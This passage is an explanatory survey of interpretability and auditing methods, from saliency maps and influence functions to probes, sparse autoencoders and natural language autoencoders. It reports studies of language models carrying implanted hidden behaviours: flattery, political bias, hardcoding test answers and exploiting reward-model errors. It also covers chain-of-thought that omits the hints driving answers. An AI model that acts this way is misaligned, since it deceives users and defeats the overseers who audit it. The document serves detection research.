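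Kim's team also compared TCAV with heatmaps. They trained networks on captioned pictures, with some captions naming the wrong object, and estimated how much each network used the picture by testing it without captions. TCAV's scores closely matched these estimates. When 50 people used heatmaps to rate the importance of the picture and the caption, they correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a fair warning about heatmaps, though the team that ran the comparison also invented TCAV.

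TCAV represents each concept as a direction in the activations, which is accurate for some features but not others. It also tests only the concepts the user lists.

### Influential training examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace a decision back to the training data. They ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every training example would take far too long, so they estimate the effect. The influence of giving a training example z slightly more weight is

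I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z from n examples changes the test loss by about −I/n.

The formula is easy to check on a model that outputs the same number w for every input, with a loss of ½(w − y)². If 100 training answers average 1, training sets w to 1, and H is 1. For a training example with y = 3 the gradient is −2, and for a test example with y = 2 it is −1, so I = −2. The formula predicts that removing the training example will raise the test loss by 0.02. Retraining without it gives w = 97/99 and raises the loss by 0.0204.

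This gives an auditor a ranking of training examples. If the test picture and all the top-ranked pictures have a copyright tag, the model may be relying on the tag.

Koh and Liang's estimates of how individual training examples affect a prediction closely matched the results of real retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks, and later researchers found the estimates fragile for deeper networks. The method also requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not get.

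### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed, as a minimal test, that an explanation of a model should change if the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working down until nothing the network had learned was left, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step.

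The heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person could easily have missed the change.

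In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized them. The network could only guess on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The methods that did badly produced heatmaps much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Such heatmaps look convincing because edges often coincide with the object.

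*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, showed that the test's results depend on the pictures used. On tasks where each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The 2018 result still shows that a plausible heatmap is weak evidence of what the model computes, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is useless everywhere.

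A newer experiment comes closer to an auditor's problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help predict the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the class.

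All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. Two of the methods were forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, run with the same settings as when it highlighted the copyright tag in the horse study.

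Some of that importance was deserved, because the watermark did affect the output of networks trained without it: they did slightly worse on pictures that had one. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of each value, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. But an auditor who sees a highlighted watermark needs to know whether the model learned to rely on it, and these heatmaps hardly helped to show that.

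The finding about the horses still holds because the researchers also cut the tag out of the picture and saw the classifier's answer change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a complaint that heatmaps often serve as descriptive aids rather than claims that a test could refute. The claim that this classifier needs the tag could be refuted by a test that takes a minute with an image editor.

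### Faults that nobody has pointed out

In all of these successes, somebody either knew what to look for or happened to look at the right picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which nobody knows what to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognizing dog breeds. They created faulty models by adding a signal (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of a single class.

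To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. If j is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

P[ model answers j after someone adds the signal to x ]

over pictures x that lack the signal and that the model does not already place in class j. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all the signals and classes.

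They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. They used it in four ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. High is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the faulty and sound models' heatmaps of ordinary pictures without the tag. A high value is bad, because it means that a person who has only such pictures would see nothing unusual.
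- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps of tagged pictures. A high value is bad, because the sound model then looks faulty too.
- A second version of the false-alarm measure compares the sound model's heatmap with the ideal one that marks only the tag.

For the tag on hand X-rays, the values were:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal |
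|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it to some extent when the model did not. For gradients on the dog pictures, the sound model's heatmap was closer to the ideal heatmap for a faulty model (0.76) than the faulty model's own heatmap was (0.71). The blur was much harder to find, and no method scored above 0.35 for it on any task, even on the known-signal measure.

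TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones. Ranking the training examples worked if someone chose a test picture that contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked examples then contained it too. The researchers also tried a program that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

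Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals a fault that the user does not already suspect. The unknown-signal column supports this for guided backpropagation, whose values ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 over the three tasks. The other three methods had values from 0.32 to 0.42, mostly in the range that the researchers call weak similarity. By that standard, these methods' heatmaps for the faulty model looked quite different from those for the sound model, even on pictures without a tag.

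That still wouldn't help an auditor who has only one model. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the fault, because two sound models trained with different random seeds may also produce different heatmaps, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison.

The problem may be the unknown-signal measure itself. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested it on artificial heatmaps of simple shapes. Ideal heatmaps, which pointed to the fault whenever they could, scored 0.991, and random noise scored 0.996. A measure that scores ideal heatmaps and noise almost the same can't settle the question. The conclusion therefore depends largely on the study of what people did with the explanations.

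### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo's team asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw explanations from one of three methods, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

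| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not reject the faulty models with any explanation method, since every median rating was at least 3, the middle of the scale. Informed participants rejected them only with TCAV.

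But some explanations did help. Without any, uninformed participants gave faulty and sound models the same median rating. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the faulty models one point lower, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. The training examples lowered the ratings of faulty and sound models equally, so they seem only to have made people more suspicious in general.

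Two of the methods made people somewhat warier of faulty models, so calling the methods "ineffective" goes further than the study supports. That wariness might prompt further tests without stopping a faulty model from going into use. Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure, because a small shift in the answers can produce a one-point gap.

### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo's team used a program instead of a person to judge the explanations. For each kind of artificial fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes and produced explanations from all of them. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks to tell which came from faulty ones, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

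On one collection of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. On another, it was right at least 98.7% of the time with heatmaps. It was often right even with pictures that lacked the signal and were not in the affected class, where a person would see nothing odd.

These results show that explanations can contain information about a fault that people miss. They don't show that anyone could use that information to find an unknown fault, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks already known to have or lack the fault it was looking for. The classifier also did better than it could have by looking for the signal alone. In the team's artificial test, it did no better than chance on ideal heatmaps of pictures that lacked the signal and came from unaffected classes, but it scored 59% to 100% on real heatmaps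 of such pictures. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a shortcut in one class changes how a network processes the others.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) also reports a more favorable result. The researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a network that recognizes emotions in speech, and their explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In a network that had not learned to rely on coughs, the same method still gave a cough some importance but ranked the word "great" higher. The cough was audible and confined to one place, like the hospital tag and unlike the blur.

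Some shortcuts may have no visible form. Networks can identify a patient's sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally can't say which features reveal them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) therefore proposes comparing heatmaps statistically over many scans instead of inspecting them one at a time. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) addresses the problem that researchers must already suspect a shortcut before they can test for it. A language model reads the training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that have no logical connection with the task, each written as a small program that detects it in a text. Another model then edits texts so that the researchers can test whether the pattern affects the classifier. This gives researchers more possible shortcuts to test, but the list will still omit any that neither the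 language model nor a person proposes.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like an explanation of the answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

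*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model's reasoning includes the hints it used. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

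Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of runs with a hint. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that suggested the user's preferred answer (53.9%).

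The exact figures depend on who judges the text. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap between 40% and 90% is too large to come from the choice of judge, but small differences between models mean little.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. A text can also mention the professor without admitting that the professor decided the matter. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

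*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if the text describes the steps that really led to the answer and omits only what prompted them. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring if it tends to reveal dangerous behavior. One result that Young cites offers some support. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

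An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has a good lead if the model's reasoning mentions an improper cue. But a cue may have decided the answer even when the reasoning omits it, and even the best model in Young's study left it out in one case in ten.

### Models that are readable from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should stop explaining black boxes and instead use models designed to be readable. She pointed out that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs.

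For tables of named quantities, the evidence mostly supports Rudin against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret program that US courts use. In the loan data from the section on equal test scores, a readable two-layer additive model was slightly more accurate than boosted decision trees. A shortcut in a readable model is also easy to see. If a rule list for the two-hospital example began with "if the scan comes from hospital A, answer ill", a reader could find the problem without a heatmap.

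Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin gives the example of a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. Another design, the concept bottleneck, first predicts concepts that experts have named and then bases its answer only on those. Lee and Liu's team report that such a model graded knee arthritis significantly better after experts corrected its intermediate predictions. But experts have to label the concepts, and the labels do not transfer easily to other tasks. Also, only the step from concepts to answer is readable. The network that finds a bone spur in an X-ray is as opaque as any other, and could be relying on traces of the scanner in the image.

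The case for interpretable models is weakest for text. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a weighted sum of five to ten features might suit a medical table but is unsuitable for documents. A longer sum is accurate more often but soon has too many terms to follow, which is Søgaard's point about size. No short list of rules can translate a contract or write a program, so the choice Rudin describes is not yet available for general-purpose language models.

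A company that already has an accurate model may also object to the expense of replacing it, since explanations can be added without retraining. Rudin answers that the harm from a faulty decision about bail or surgery outweighs the expense of building a second model. This is persuasive for tabular data, where a second model is often inexpensive to build.

People can have trouble spotting errors even in a model they can read. In an experiment that Adebayo's team cites, participants could see every coefficient of a linear model that predicted house prices, but still found it difficult to catch its mistakes.

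## Searching a language model's internals for hidden behaviour

Nobody can yet build a general-purpose language model that a person could read like a list of rules. But an auditor with white-box access can record a model's activations while it answers and search them for things that don't show up in its answers. The main tools for this are linear probes, sparse autoencoders and, since May 2026, natural language autoencoders. A probe finds only what the auditor already suspects, while the other two are meant to find things the auditor didn't think to look for.

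### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from one layer's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model registers that a user is asking for medical advice. The auditor labels several hundred messages by hand, runs the model on them, and saves the activations h at a chosen layer. A training program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

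p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for the medical messages and close to 0 for the others. It uses the usual logarithmic loss, but adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. With w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, an activation of (1.2, 0.3) gives p = 0.83, and one of (0.3, 0.9) gives p = 0.31.

TCAV, the method that tests for stripes or redness in an image network, finds its directions with the same kind of classifier. A probe needs only one weighted sum per token, which is little enough computation to run it on all of a model's input and output.

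Probes are trained on labelled examples, and an auditor can't label examples of a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Like the model itself, a probe can learn a shortcut, such as detecting message length if the medical messages in the sample happen to be longer than the rest. Even if a probe is accurate, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For each direction d_i on the list, it computes a strength

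f_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

and then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training sets all the e, b, c and d values by minimizing

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

over many millions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the directions in use, so training favors explaining each activation with as few as possible. Engineers fix the length of every d_i at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny.

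The penalty has side effects. If one direction explains an activation of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the autoencoder reads 0.95 instead of 1, and it misses any feature weaker than 0.05. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.)

When two explanations fit equally well, the penalty also favours the one that adds less to the loss, which can be the wrong one. In the pentagon network, for example, features A and C, each at strength 1, together produce the same activations as B alone at strength 0.618. Describing these activations as A and C adds 2λ to the loss, while B adds only 0.618λ, so a sparse autoencoder would represent them as B even if A and C were the features present.

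After training, each direction is only a list of numbers. To label it, researchers collect the texts where it is strongest, and a person or (usually) another language model writes a short description of what the texts have in common. These labels are guesses, like "dog face" for a map in an image network. Barez and colleagues list further problems in their November 2026 review: some directions never become active, some duplicate others, and training again with a new random seed can produce different ones.

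### Natural language autoencoders

The newest tool produces a paragraph of English instead of a list of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from copies of the model under study:

1. They run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
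2. A copy called the verbalizer receives h in place of a word and generates a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an activation R(z).
4. The training program compares R(z) with h and adjusts both copies to make |h − R(z)|² smaller on average.

The reconstructor learns from derivatives in the usual way, but the verbalizer can't, because choosing words is a random step that derivatives don't pass through. Instead, the program has the verbalizer write several texts about the same activation, then makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more probable.

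The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions from text miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The loss doesn't require z to be readable or to be about h. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores kept improving. The team prevents this by first training the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. In a critical blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) points out that the "internal monologue" style of the results therefore partly reflects how Opus 4.5 portrays such a monologue. This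 is a good reason not to treat the tone of the texts as evidence, and the team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

Some evidence suggests that the content does matter. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with the related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that token. About half the time, the model then ended its second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of the other endings were odd.

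### A test with 56 altered models

It is hard to measure how well any of these tools finds hidden behavior, because nobody knows what is hidden in an ordinary model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models whose hidden behavior is known. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with one of 14 implanted behaviors. Some flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the models are asked about these behaviors, their answers seldom reveal them.

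The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success |
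|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

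The best tool needs only black-box access. A helper writes many different openings, and the model continues each one as plain text, outside the chat format.

Of the tools in the table, only steering requires access to the model's internals. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Here, the direction was computed from pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The researchers tested four other internal tools: a second form of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

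For models that the team had made less resistant to confessing, internal tools raised average success across all five from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it. When they had learned it from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On the more resistant models, agents with internal tools did worse than agents that could only chat, by 3.5 points in one group and 3.8 in the other.

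The comparison puts internal tools at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. Without a helper, the three best black-box methods were no better than chat, so their advantage came from the helper rather than the type of access. The internal tools had no such helper, although the researchers did filter the tools' output through several stages. Most of the internal tools also read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If a behavior appears only in discussions of Russian foreign policy, the activations for a general question may contain little trace of it.

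### Why evidence may not help the agent

In preliminary checks, the researchers tested only whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behavior. Some tools that did well on these checks did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agents used the tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

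Misleading output also wasted the agents' time. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Agents given Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found one behavior, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the reports. But they found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents that could only chat with the model.

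The hardest step for the agents was forming a hypothesis from the evidence. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. They had to think of this fault among everything that could be wrong with a model, which is harder than seeing the connection once someone has named the fault.

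The sparse autoencoder helped a lot when its feature labels were closer to the hidden behaviour. Some models express skepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific laws. On one of them, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose feature labels included AI governance and criticism of government. Agents still did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

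The agent was a small model, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may also rely less on helpers like the one that wrote prompts for the best black-box tools.

### The hidden-motivation test

Natural language autoencoders came out too late for that comparison, but Anthropic tested them on a similar problem. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, that all followed from one motivation. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 scoring errors as common to all reward models, and the researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. To win, an auditor had to go beyond listing the habits and find that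 the model knew about these errors and was exploiting them.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an auditing agent with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the target model's training data. Agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer on the answer, and found texts describing the habit as a known reward model bias.

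A tool that fails in more than 85% of attempts can still be useful if it is practical to run many times. If runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, at least one run in ten will succeed 75% of the time, compared with 26% if each has a 3% chance. An auditor who didn't know the answer would still have to pick the right report out of the ten.

The sparse autoencoder didn't help here. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. In earlier work on the same target, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only if its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it was then a complicated way of searching those documents.

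The new tool also had help from earlier research, which had found a feature for reward model bias just before the middle of the network, so the team placed the tool there. When they placed it two thirds of the way through, its texts mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it had learned from the invented documents indirectly, though the same would be true in a real audit.

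The paper reports that the tool helped agents win more often even when they could search all of the training data, so Dubach goes too far in arguing that it helps only when the data is withheld. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the tool added nothing. Those agents also did better than the ones that could search all of the data. The agents with all of the data tended to look in the later stages, where they expected to find the fault.

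### Invented details and cost

Texts from a natural language autoencoder contain many false claims. For the couplet about the rabbit, one text mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original text. General statements, such as that a passage is about Korean historical records, were correct more often than names and quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it came up at several neighboring tokens. The researchers recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

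This checking works only for claims about the input. If a text describes the model as planning to mislead a grader, the input contains no passage to compare that claim with.

Computing requirements also limit the tool. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full means generating five million tokens. The team considers reading longer transcripts in full impractical, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. Training a verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

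Outside researchers have suggested that the false claims come from the training objective. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text carries enough information to pick out the activation, and that a text can do this even if it describes the activation wrongly. If a text that names the wrong Korean king leads to the same reconstruction as one that names the right king, training doesn't favour the right one.

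*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one claim at a time in texts describing activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and checked whether the activation could still be reconstructed as well from the text. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% made a measurable difference. This is a lower bound because the check is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole text did little harm, while removing the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the text's general meaning seems to matter much more than its details.

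In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to choose which of two texts matched an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons between the activation's own text and a text for another activation. When the alternative was the same text with one false claim edited in, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. That figure comes from just 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to spot errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similarly found that removing true claims harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but too irregularly to check any single claim.

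Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. In Anthropic's tests on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as growing with training in three families of open-weight models, and proposes a different training objective to curb it. The results may differ because of the models or because of how each team counts false claims.

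Training can also reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage in which another model rewards true statements about the input and penalizes false ones. This made the texts substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague. They also found that long training can make a natural language autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks even while its reconstructions keep improving, as one would expect if the training objective differs from what an auditor needs.

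### What implanted behaviors can show

AuditBench and the hidden-motivation test both use faults that researchers put in on purpose, since this is the only way to know the right answer in advance. These faults may be unusually easy to detect, because training a finished model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave a strong trace. For instance, if a model is trained to keep a secret word, the word can show up in its activations even when the conversation is unrelated to it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong.

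In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of implanting a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They implanted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often in each version. Internal tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others, so a tool's success rate on implanted behaviours depends partly on how they were implanted. When the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, it was often harder to find than when they added it afterwards. No ranking of the other methods held for every quirk,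 tool and model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied naturally occurring behaviors rather than implanted ones. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 then picked out unexpected behavior and edited the prompts to look for its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of results for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it.

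The researchers then used these experiments to test the tools. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change how often the behavior occurred. It made these predictions with the conversation alone, and again with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. Some of the researchers had helped invent activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

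The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it led to, but not the causal link between them. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's texts described that link in only 0.6% of cases. With a natural fault, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, like the word "max", so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

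This is strong evidence that success on implanted faults doesn't automatically carry over, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless. Karvonen and colleagues studied only faults whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt, and anyone can find those by making the edit. They also barred the predictor from changing the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself.

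### Replies in the wrong language

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example, a distressed user wrote in English late at night and mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. This is the best-documented case of a tool for inspecting a model's internals leading to the cause of an unplanned fault.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer over the conversation and found references to Russian well before the reply, even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the verbalizer's texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to be responding as if English were not the user's first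 language. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

The search confirmed the cause, so this case doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer, but how much the verbalizer contributed is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues described the fault to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. The right one was among the first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts with Opus 4.1 and in 6 of 10 with Opus 4.5. The researchers might therefore have found the cause by asking a chatbot, but they would have had several guesses to check, and Karvonen's team wrote its description knowing the answer.

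In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the correct answer to a math problem and then repeatedly stated a wrong one. Anthropic's researchers already suspected that it had memorized the problem along with a wrong answer, and they used the verbalizer to investigate.

### The dispute over internal tools

Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ways of building probes on 113 classification tasks. When the researchers could also choose probes built on sparse autoencoder features, their results got slightly worse under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 labeled examples per task. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, the team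 said it was moving away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and toward methods that measurably help with particular safety problems.

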